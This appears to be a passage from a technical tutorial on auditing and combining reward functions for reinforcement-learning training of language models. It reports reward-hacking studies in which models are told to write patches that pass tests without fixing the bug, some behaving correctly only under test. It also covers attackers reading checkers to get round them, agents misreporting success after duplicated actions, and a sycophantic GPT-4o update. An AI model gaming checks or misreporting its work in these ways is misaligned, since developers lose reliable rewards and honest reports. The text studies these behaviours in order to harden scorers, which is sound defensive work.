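Typed-in results can test a formula, but they can't show what a judge will do with a slightly different answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a test that covers the judge and the formula together. Before any training, the researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in several ways and recorded the average change in each reward, in points out of 100:

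| Edit | Sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric | One overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

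Under the sum, an answer could gain 7.3 points by naming one more item and lose only 0.9 by dropping its most important advice. If the two effects add up, an answer with both edits scores about six points higher. Recommending an unnecessary and risky test did not lower the score, because no criterion forbade it. A developer could have found these problems without training a model.

The paraphrase is the control because an edit that keeps the meaning shouldn't change the score. The researchers conclude that changes much larger than one point aren't judge noise. But an average change of one point could result from large rises and falls that cancel out, so the interval around each average is better evidence. For naming an item, the interval is 5.9 to 8.7 under the sum and −0.1 to 4.5 under ProRubric, so ProRubric may not reward naming at all. An author with 30 answers instead of 300 should expect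 intervals about three times as wide. The interval under the sum would then be roughly 7.3 ± 4.4, which is still narrow enough to detect the effect of naming but too wide to detect an effect of 2 points.

Deleting the key advice didn't lower any of the rewards by much. The largest drop was 2.2 points, under ProRubric. One likely reason is that the untrained model's answers already failed many of the groups, so they had no credit left to lose there. The rest of the answer may also have implied the missing advice. A deletion test should start with answers that earn the credit, then check that they lose it when the relevant sentences are removed.

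The same edits can test a single criterion, such as the one on scope and fit to the user that the researchers added to every rubric. Here is how often the judge marked the untrained model's answers as failing it, before and after editing:

| Version of the answer | Failed the added criterion |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% |
| Paraphrased | 56.3% |
| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
| Mildly inappropriate recommendation inserted | 80.5% |
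| Rubric terms added | 81.7% |

Deleting the key sentence had almost the same effect as a paraphrase. Adding rubric terms had as much effect as inserting a bad recommendation, so the criterion responds to added material whether or not it is harmful. A second judge reviewed a sample of the failures and found that 52.0% of those on the original answers were unwarranted. The criterion still improved the trained models, but its wording is misleading about what it measures.

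The edit test is good at finding what a reward favors, but it can't reliably predict how training on that reward will change a policy. Naming an item raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, and lowered it by 0.8 in science. Training on the sum did the most damage in medicine, as these figures would suggest, but the second most in science, where 195 of the 300 naming edits left the reward unchanged. The researchers explain the science result with another edit, adding correct material that nobody asked for, which raised the reward there by 10.8 points. However, the same edit raised the reward by 18.9 points in writing, where the models improved.

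Edits can change more than intended. The researchers tried to compare material added at the end of an answer with the same material worked into the text. Even in pairs matched for length, the second version was 14% to 17% longer, so they couldn't attribute the remaining differences to position.

For code, the natural control is a formatter, a program that changes the layout of code but not what it does. If a tidy file has one blank line between its functions, a formatter that follows PEP 8 adds a second, which the tutorial's style check penalizes. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this harmless edit lowers the score by 0.12, while breaking one of the ten tests lowers it by only 0.07. In the revised scorer the reductions are 0.04 and 0.09, so breaking a test now lowers the score more than formatting does. The style check itself still needs fixing, because formatting a file correctly shouldn't lower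 its score at all.

### Component scores left over from earlier answers

A scorer can return the right total and still report the wrong scores for its parts. In OpenEnv's April 2026 code, the parts that a sequence skips keep their previous scores in a field called `last_score`. Suppose the revised coding scorer grades A and then E:

| Part | Stored after A | Stored after E |
|---|---|---|
| Compile gate | 1.0 | 0 |
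| Test gate | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Style | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.96 | 0 |

The total for E is correct, but a developer who reads the log will think that a program that didn't compile passed every test, and may look for a bug in the sandbox. The averages per component are also wrong, because every program that stops at the compile gate adds another copy of the previous program's scores.

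If the first answer fails to compile, the skipped parts have no stored score, so the tutorial's code for printing component scores crashes when Python tries to format an empty value as a decimal. The developer will at least notice the crash.

Clearing the scores between episodes solves only part of the problem. In the April code, the base class's `reset` function does nothing, and none of the containers overrides it. According to a comment in OpenEnv's August 2026 documentation, a reset clears the cached `last_score`, so either the code had changed by then or the comment is wrong. Even a working reset would not help when an agent edits its function several times within one episode, as it may, and the tutorial's evaluation loop never calls `reset`. To check an installed version, an author can score A, then score E without a reset, and see whether the style part still holds 0.6.

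The safest repair is for the calling code to clear `last_score` on every part before scoring each answer. Doing this in a pre-hook on the container can also erase the new scores. Pre-hooks are supposed to run before a check, but when all the parts are synchronous, the April version of `Sequential` and `WeightedSum` runs the container's pre-hooks after the parts have finished.

The faulty reset can also affect totals. The April code's reset never reaches a `TrajectoryRubric`, which scores a whole episode, when it is inside a weighted sum. The rubric can then carry one episode's record into the next, which the documentation warns against. A test can run the same episode twice, with a reset in between, and check that the score and the number of recorded steps are the same both times.

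Storing the component scores with the answer they belong to would prevent the confusion. *Implement multi-component reward schema and REPL rubric metadata* (adithya-s-k, 2026) proposes this for one OpenEnv environment. Each step's observation would include the component scores, the total and the name of the combination rule. An automated reviewer objected that a scorer shouldn't modify the observation it is grading. The contributor's test run skipped the tests for the environment itself.

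Whatever the format, the log should mark a skipped part as "not run", because recording a zero would also be misleading. If 60% of programs compile and their average style score is 0.9, counting the rest as zero lowers the average to 0.54. The model's style will then appear to improve whenever more of its programs compile.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Hand-picked pairs and edits cover only the cases an author thinks of, so a single number measuring how far a scorer is from the intended reward would be useful. The best-known candidate is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by scale, a constant or potential-based shaping, because none of these changes which policy is best.

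EPIC first puts each reward into a standard form. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the standardized reward is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount, and the author chooses the distributions from which the capital letters are random draws. Any shaping term cancels out. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of moves, and converts it into a distance from 0 to 1:

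$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

For a scorer that grades one answer per prompt, the standard form is the score minus the prompt's average score, plus a constant. With a single prompt, EPIC therefore depends only on the correlation between the two sets of scores.

The coding example shows why a small EPIC distance can be misleading. If the revised scorer is the intended reward and the five answers count equally, changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 while keeping both gates gives a distance of only 0.07, even though B now scores higher than A. A scorer that gives the five answers 1.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 keeps the author's order, but its distance is 0.34. EPIC compares the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order, and the big gap between working and useless programs dominates the result.

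The distance also depends on which answers the author includes. On A and B alone, the scorer with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is at the maximum distance of 1, because the two scorers disagree about the only pair. Early in training, a policy may produce mostly answers like D and E, and later produce mostly answers like A and B. A distance measured on the early answers would not reflect the disagreement that matters later.

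Two later methods address other weaknesses. DARD, from Wulfe and colleagues (2022), uses a model of the environment to avoid judging rewards on moves that could never happen. This helps in robotics, but when a model writes text, the next state is the old text with more added, so impossible moves are a smaller worry. STARC, from Skalse and colleagues (2023), is a family of distances that give both upper and lower bounds on how much worse a policy could do by optimizing one reward instead of the other. Those bounds cover every possible policy, but calculating the distance exactly for a medical question would require scoring every possible answer, which nobody can do.

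The larger obstacle is that all three methods need the intended reward as a second function. A rubric author usually has a few dozen graded answers and some firm opinions about which of two answers should score higher. Someone who could compute the intended reward for any answer would train on it. The distances are more useful when both rewards exist and one is too slow or expensive for training, such as when a developer wants to replace a strong judge with a cheaper one. The developer can then score the same recent answers with both judges and calculate the distance, but should still check the ranked pairs separately.

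## Searching for wrong answers that score well

The lookup program from the earlier test collection stores the expected outputs of the ten tests instead of reversing the string. If its code is tidy, the revised coding scorer gives it 1.0, more than A's 0.96. No choice of weights, gates or groups can fix this, because every rule receives the same perfect test result. An author who thinks of the lookup program can add tests, but a policy in training may find wrong answers that the author never considered.

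An audit gives that search to a capable model. The model reads the task, and sometimes the tests, and tries to write an answer that passes without doing the task. The auditor then has to confirm that each passing answer is wrong, most directly by running it beside a reference solution on inputs that the tests don't use. For example, the lookup program fails on a new string that the reference solution reverses correctly.

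### An audit of SWE-bench Verified

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, applied this method to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in open-source Python projects. The paper's November 2026 revision corrects several results from the June original. Rajan gave the attacking model the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the project's own fix, labelled as the fix it must not write. The model proposed up to three patches per task, and Rajan ran those for which it reported fairly high confidence.

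Rajan first used a text comparison to remove passing patches that differed from the reference fix only in spacing, comments or other trivial ways. For the rest, another model wrote a short program that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan checked whether the results differed from the reference's. A task counts as hackable if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the reference.

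| Attacker | Tasks it passed | Different on any input | Different on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 31 to 33 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 22 to 28 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Each run with the stronger model found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but the three runs together found 35, so even a strong attacker misses some each time. Typical wrong patches handled only the inputs used in the tests, or behaved correctly only while a test was running.

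The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs from the reference only on inputs nobody mentioned may be a valid alternative fix. The 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so neither column is a good estimate for the whole benchmark.

Rajan also attacked newer benchmarks, mostly with one blind attempt per task and one with the tests visible. The attacker found confirmed hacks on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. SWE-bench Pro V2's maintainers had already spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks.

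### When the "exploit" is the correct fix

In three of the 14 tasks that Sonnet 4 passed, every passing patch was the correct fix. Counting these three as hackable would raise the rate from 22.4% to 28.6%, the figure in the June version.

The problem is worse when the attacker can't see the reference. With the reference hidden, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches (31%) were the correct fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when it was visible. Many of these bugs have small fixes, so the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. The model may also have memorized some fixes from public code. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show whether a patch is right or wrong, and an attacker's claim to have cheated is poor evidence that it did.

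Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They instructed three models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks, and a judge classified only 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks. They counted 323 tasks (16%) as hackable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), reports the same total of 3,632 hacks, but across 409 of 1,860 tasks. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the earlier paper counts 13 of 89 tasks as hackable and the later one 47. Removing tasks that appear in several benchmarks may explain part of the difference, but these rates are rough.

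Leaderboard results can't replace the check against the reference. Across 134 public submissions, the solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. This gap is weak confirmation of the audit, because flagging every task on which Sonnet 5.5 could pass the tests, honestly or not, gives a gap of 27.1 points. Most of the gap therefore comes from some tasks being easier to pass. When Rajan pooled three attacker runs and compared hackable tasks with equally passable ones, a modest effect remained.

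### From a difference to a wrong answer

The same comparison can be run on answers that a scorer has already rewarded. SWE-smith, a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working code, includes 5,016 agent attempts that its developers used to train a coding model. They kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. Rajan set aside patches that matched the reference fix and got a clear result on 873 of the others:

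| Finding | Attempts | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on a case that the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

A model reviewed the 169 differences in the middle row and classified 60 as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless, for example because only the formatting differed, and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the rewarded patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did, so the reference isn't always right. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and added 32 more. The rate of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled these cases. The same method found wrong fixes in 5.4% of attempts from R2E-Gym, another training set, and 2.3% of a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

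Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *TestJack*. They audited 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks and refuted 34.4% of them, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

TestJack's main contribution is a rule for where new tests should come from. Write $B(T)$ for the behaviour that the existing tests check, $B(P)$ for the behaviour that the task's wording requires, and $B(G)$ for everything the reference does. If the task is well formed,

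$$B(T) \subseteq B(P) \subseteq B(G)$$

Wrong answers that pass must violate a behaviour in $B(P)$ that is not in $B(T)$. Tests copied from the reference's behaviour cover all of $B(G)$, including its arbitrary choices. If the reference function returns an empty string when given a number, and the task never mentions numbers, such a test would reject a program that raises an error instead. Tests written only from the task's wording avoid that problem, but the model writing them may get the expected result wrong. TestJack therefore writes each test from a stated or implied requirement and keeps it only if the reference passes. A second agent then rereads the task, ignoring the reference, and removes tests that require more than the task does.

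On DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of passing attempts, while Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches out of 1,344, or 0.9%. The two audits used different models and attempts, but they seem to disagree largely because they defined "wrong" differently. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the patches (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two model reviewers both called 47 of those wrong. A stricter review of those 47 confirmed 12 as wrong, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan treats the 12 as a lower bound.

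### Attacking a rubric instead of a test suite

Rubrics that need a judge are harder to audit because there is often no reference to run. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that the supplied documents can't answer, so the honest reply is to explain what is missing. It pairs each question with a certificate listing which claims the documents allow.

One question asks for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents contain no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%", as though no evidence meant no effect. An attacking model that followed the rubric scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36. Changing the weights wouldn't fix this, and a gate on that criterion would make it worse, because the criterion rewards a wrong answer.

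The attacker found a dishonest answer that scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics. In 45 attempts, it never exploited rubrics written to match the certificates. But the measured rate depends heavily on who decides that an answer is dishonest. On 45 hard questions, with the same rubrics from one model and the same attacks and scores, changing only who made that decision moved the exploitation rate from 33.3% to 75.6%. An auditor who can run code has a much firmer basis for judging whether an answer is dishonest.

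### Repairing the scorer

The usual repair is a new test that the exploit fails. It has to meet two conditions, and both can be checked by running it:

- the reference solution passes
- the wrong answer fails

Rajan had a model write such tests for the hackable SWE-bench tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some used the wrong import path, and one asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior. Adding these tests without checking them would have made correct fixes fail.

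Running each test on the reference filters out these mistakes, but it can't show whether a test catches the exploit. Rajan's original pipeline left that decision to a judge, so Rajan checked the judge by running the tests on the exploits. With the filter in use, there were 42 cases where the judge had said the test worked and execution could decide. The judge was wrong in 16 of them, and in all 16 the correct fix and the exploit both passed. Without the filter, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

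Two bugs in the pipeline, neither of which raised an error, had also gone unnoticed. The pipeline had read exploit texts from a file that a later run had overwritten, and a verification script had run the tests after applying only the parts of each patch that fitted. The corrected pipeline stops if a patch doesn't apply in full. It has since produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that Rajan has now confirmed in the SWE-smith data.

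A repair can pass both checks and still reject other correct answers. Zhong and colleagues ran a loop in which one model attacks, a second repairs the checker, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the loop cut a stronger model's attack success rate from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%.

In their experiment on KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, the reference solution was the only safeguard. The repaired checker blocked a standard way of submitting code that the reference didn't use, so the reference kept passing even though the final checker rejected every honest attempt by two other models. Relaxing two of the new defences restored acceptance to between 92% and 98% without letting the known attacks succeed again.

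Zeng and colleagues therefore accept a repair only after three checks. A reviewer confirms that it hasn't removed or weakened a real requirement, a collection of known good solutions still passes, and a model that hasn't seen the reference or the checker solves the task afresh. They also run the checker in a separate sandbox, so that an agent can't tamper with it directly. Here are their results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with GPT-5.6-Luna making the repairs and the stronger Claude Opus 5 attacking:

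| Checker | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed after reading the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, no acceptance checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| One repair, with acceptance checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Repeated attack and repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The one-off repairs could use up to 15 successful attacks, but repeated rounds still did better, probably because each repair changes which attacks are left to find. However, the last column shows that an attacker that can read the repaired checker still succeeds on most attempts, so it is still worth hiding the checker's source code from the policy.

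### Corrupting the reference's output

Another kind of search needs no attacking model. Like Ray's fuzzing, it damages correct answers in predefined ways and runs the scorer on the damaged versions. Here the correct answers are the reference solution's outputs.

Rajan tried this on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, where agents produce outputs such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. The 780 damaged versions were scaled, given random noise, shuffled, cut short, or filled with constants, infinities or NaN. On 35 tasks, the scorer accepted no output that was clearly wrong beyond the task's stated precision. On four, it accepted outputs that were scaled or corrupted beyond that precision. On the remaining task, the scorer checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when the locations of those minima were all NaN.

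The attacking models had missed all five of these faults. One-shot attacks hadn't passed any of the five tasks, and an agent given an hour per task and told to get round the grader scored zero on the four it finished and on the other 57 tasks in its run. An attacker looks for a shortcut that earns the reward, whereas damaging the output tests every tolerance and every field, including those that no attacker thought to get wrong. A policy could still drift into such a gap by accident. Damaged outputs, however, would never reveal the lookup program, because it produces exactly the right values for the inputs it knows.

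Rajan repaired four of the five scorers. The fifth still accepts a map whose values are all 1.34 times too large. To fix it, an expert must decide how much error the scientific method allows.

A good set of damaged outputs also includes some that should pass. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that its scorers accepted numerical changes of up to 0.99 times the stated tolerance and rejected those of 1.01 times and above. After the researchers used these experiments to adjust the scorers, the scorers accepted all 7,065 valid outputs and rejected all 28,808 invalid ones. Because of that adjustment, the perfect result is weak evidence of how the scorers would handle kinds of damage the researchers didn't try.

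### Doing the task and something else besides

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) looked for runs that do the task but also change something nobody asked for, whereas the earlier searches all look for answers that fail to do the task. AppWorld tests agents on simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena tests them in a web browser on ServiceNow, a business software platform.

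Abrich edited each benchmark's reference solution by hand. Some edited solutions left out part of the work or entered a wrong value, while others did everything correctly but also made an extra change. After each run, a separate check read the resulting data to find what had changed, and then the benchmark's own checker graded the run.

| Edit | AppWorld runs passed | WorkArena runs passed |
|---|---|---|
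| Work missing or wrong | 0 of 168 | 9 of 93, all harmless |
| Unrequested change confirmed in the data | 6 of 15 | 36 of 36 |

The nine harmless passes omitted a field whose default value was already correct. In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks. In 33 of them, the repeat added no write that the check could count, and the 15 in the table are the remaining tasks.

One of the affected AppWorld tasks asks the agent to send payment requests to colleagues who haven't paid for a work dinner. The reference solution sends three requests, but a run that sends one of them twice also passes, because the tests match requests by receiver and so treat the duplicate and the original as one entry. The other affected task adds songs to a queue, and its tests ignore a song added twice. Abrich added one count check to each set of tests, and the repaired tests rejected all six runs with duplicates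 and passed all six correct runs.

WorkArena checks for unrequested changes with a script in the page that sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the checker reads it. When the checker ran after every field instead of once at the end, it caught an extra field filled first in all 12 cases. When the extra field was filled last, it caught all four drop-down menus but still missed all eight text or reference fields. Storing the flag outside the page fixed the problem in all 12 comparisons.

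These counts don't estimate how often the checkers fail, because Abrich designed the edits after reading the checkers' code and 48 of the 84 planned WorkArena comparisons didn't produce a usable result. The unrequested changes are realistic, however. In AppWorld's published baseline runs, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request repeated the same call, although all 29 failed the task. An agent may well retry when it can't tell whether a request went through. Li (2026) studied this situation in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* and found that agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

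### A gate on forbidden changes

A scorer that only checks for required changes can't penalize a duplicate payment request, however its author weights the checks. It needs a second check, that nothing else changed, and the way the two are combined matters. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark of 224 office-software tasks, compare the data before and after each run and compute

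$$s = \text{clean} \times \sum_{a} \text{sat}_a$$

Here $\text{sat}_a$ is 1 if the run made required change $a$ and 0 if it didn't. The factor "clean" is 1 if required changes account for every difference in the data, apart from fields such as timestamps that the author chose to ignore. Otherwise it is 0, and so is the score for the whole task.

For the dinner task, suppose each of the three payment requests is one required change. The alternative to a gate is to treat "nothing else changed" as a fourth criterion with equal weight:

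| Run | Required changes only | Fourth criterion in the sum | Gate before the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three correct requests and a duplicate | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two correct requests | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

With the fourth criterion in the sum, an agent earns 0.25 for doing nothing, and asking one colleague to pay twice lowers its score no more than forgetting another. In OpenEnv, the author would put the clean check in a `Gate` at the start of a `Sequential`, followed by the weighted sum of required changes.

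A hard gate is reasonable here because a program can reliably compare two states of a database. Deciding what to allow is harder. One archived agent run that passed Abrich's repaired song-queue test had also started playing music. A strict comparison would reject that run, though a user might not mind the music. If a task has several acceptable end states, its author has to list them all or describe what they have in common. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a strict comparison for its 507 business tasks. It checks the final data against one expected state but allows any sequence of actions.

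The final data doesn't record everything, though. An agent could send an unauthorized invitation and delete it before finishing, and the recipient would still have seen it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore specifies which writes the user has authorized and reports violations separately from task completion. If the instruction is ambiguous, any write the agent makes before asking for clarification counts as a violation.

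Credit for required changes, by contrast, should depend on the final data. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) built 15 pairs of runs that ended with exactly the same goals met, where one run in each pair could exploit its history, for example by reaching a goal and then undoing it. Scorers that kept credit for the best progress ever reached gave that run 0.252 more on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 14 tests where an agent undid part of its work, these scorers never lowered the score, while scorers that read the final state always did. The results of these 14 tests follow from how the scorers are defined, so an author can predict them without running anything, by checking whether the score can ever go down.

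## Training on the combined score and checking that it still means what it did

A scorer can pass all of these tests and still train a policy towards the wrong thing, because GRPO doesn't use the scores as they stand. It converts each score $r_i$ in a group into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

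Suppose four programs pass every test, and two of them are untidy. With the tutorial's weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they score 1.00, 1.00, 0.88 and 0.88. The mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gets ±0.87.) The revised scorer gives style a weight of 0.1, which raises the untidy programs' score to 0.96, but the advantages are still ±1 and would hardly change even with a weight of 0.01.

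A group with two perfect programs and two that score zero also gets advantages of ±1, so GRPO reinforces tidiness in the first group as strongly as it reinforces working code in the second.

Style matters much less when a group contains a failure. Scores of 1.00, 1.00, 0.96 and 0 become advantages of 0.61, 0.61, 0.51 and −1.73. But such groups get rarer as the policy improves. If half of its programs pass every test, only 0.4% of groups of eight contain only passing programs, but if 90% pass, 43% of groups do. Style therefore gains influence on training even though its weight stays the same. If a judge scores the style, normalization also scales up the judge's random errors to full strength whenever the programs are otherwise equal.

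### Groups that teach nothing

If 5% of answers pass a gate and the rest score zero, $0.95^8 = 66\%$ of groups of eight contain no passing answer. Every score in such a group equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Using groups of sixteen lowers the share to 44%, but each group takes twice as much compute to generate.

Differences in difficulty between prompts make this worse. If the policy passes 10% of the time on half the prompts and never on the others, the overall pass rate is still 5%, but 72% of groups of eight are useless. When exactly one answer in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65 whatever its score, so a program that barely clears the gate with a score of 0.55 is reinforced as strongly as a perfect one.

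DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out groups in which every answer has the same reward. This avoids wasting updates on them, but it doesn't help the policy with prompts it always fails. For those prompts, a rubric author can start with easier tasks, lower the gate's threshold early in training, or give partial credit to answers below it.

### Normalizing each component before adding

One way to stop style from dominating is to subtract the mean without dividing by the spread. Under the revised scorer, the all-passing group then gets advantages of ±0.02, and the group with two failures gets ±0.5. TRL, a library for training language models, does this with `scale_rewards="none"`, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. Setting it to `"batch"` divides by the spread of the whole batch instead.

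Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalizing each component separately and adding them afterwards. Writing $r_{k,i}$ for answer $i$'s score on component $k$,

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the answers in one group. A final step normalizes these sums across the whole batch.

In the all-passing group, the test scores are identical, so they contribute nothing, and style contributes ±1 times its weight, or ±0.1. In a group where two programs pass every test, two fail every test and all four are equally tidy, tests contribute ±0.9. The final step rescales both groups by the same factor, so the ratio of the test contribution to the style contribution stays at 9 to 1, matching the weights.

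The method also discards the size of score differences within a group. A group whose style scores differ by 0.01 gets the same style advantages as one whose scores differ by 0.4, so a rubric author can't make a component matter less by giving it a narrow range. The method also helps with fewer tied groups than Liu and colleagues suggest. In their example, three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on another, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no learning signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues expect nonzero advantages.

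In a test where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to call software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. GRPO without the division by the spread reached only 29.3% accuracy and never learned the format.

A second experiment compared weights with a gate. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens (word pieces). Short answers are easier to learn than correct ones, and lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. So they tried paying the length reward only when the answer was also correct. These are the results on AIME, a difficult maths competition:

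| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version beat the untrained model. AIME has few problems, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence, but the gate improved accuracy under both methods.

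In TRL, `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"` turns on GDPO; the default is to sum first. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, the setting has an effect only with more than one reward function. An OpenEnv `WeightedSum` or `Sequential` returns a single number, so the setting does nothing with either. To use GDPO, the author has to pass tests and style to TRL as separate functions, put the weights in `reward_weights`, and write the gates into the functions, for example by making style return zero unless enough tests pass.

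### When a new signal weakens an old one

Adding a component dilutes the others even if their weights stay the same. Suppose a reward consists of one normalized signal, and a developer adds a second one with equal weight. If the two signals are unrelated, the total's correlation with the original signal drops from 1 to 0.71. If the two signals have a correlation of −0.5, the total's correlation with the original drops to 0.5.

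*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) describes a real case of dilution. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes that each looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy directly.

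OpenAI didn't publish the formula or separate tests of each change, so this is the company's own diagnosis and hasn't been confirmed by a public controlled test. Offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. After adding a signal, a developer should therefore rerun the ranked pairs and check the behavior that the old signals were protecting.

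### How much harm a flawed scorer does

Normalization causes trouble even when every component score is right. Scorers also accept wrong answers, and training experiments disagree about how much that matters.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares two sets of tests as rewards for training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Zhang registered the main analyses in advance. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used about 105 extra tests per task instead. Both sets of runs had the same tasks, random seeds and computing budget, and each run lasted 400 steps.

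The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward, but the two sets of models finished only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks. The statistical upper limit on the loss from weak tests was 0.75 points. That limit is reassuringly low but not negligible, since training improved held-out MBPP results by only 2.3 to 2.9 points in total.

The policy also didn't learn to exploit the weak tests more as training went on. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. Two other small models trained for 800 steps showed no increase either, although the experiment could have missed a moderate rise in one of them. The models already made most of the same mistakes before training. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and didn't teach new ones.

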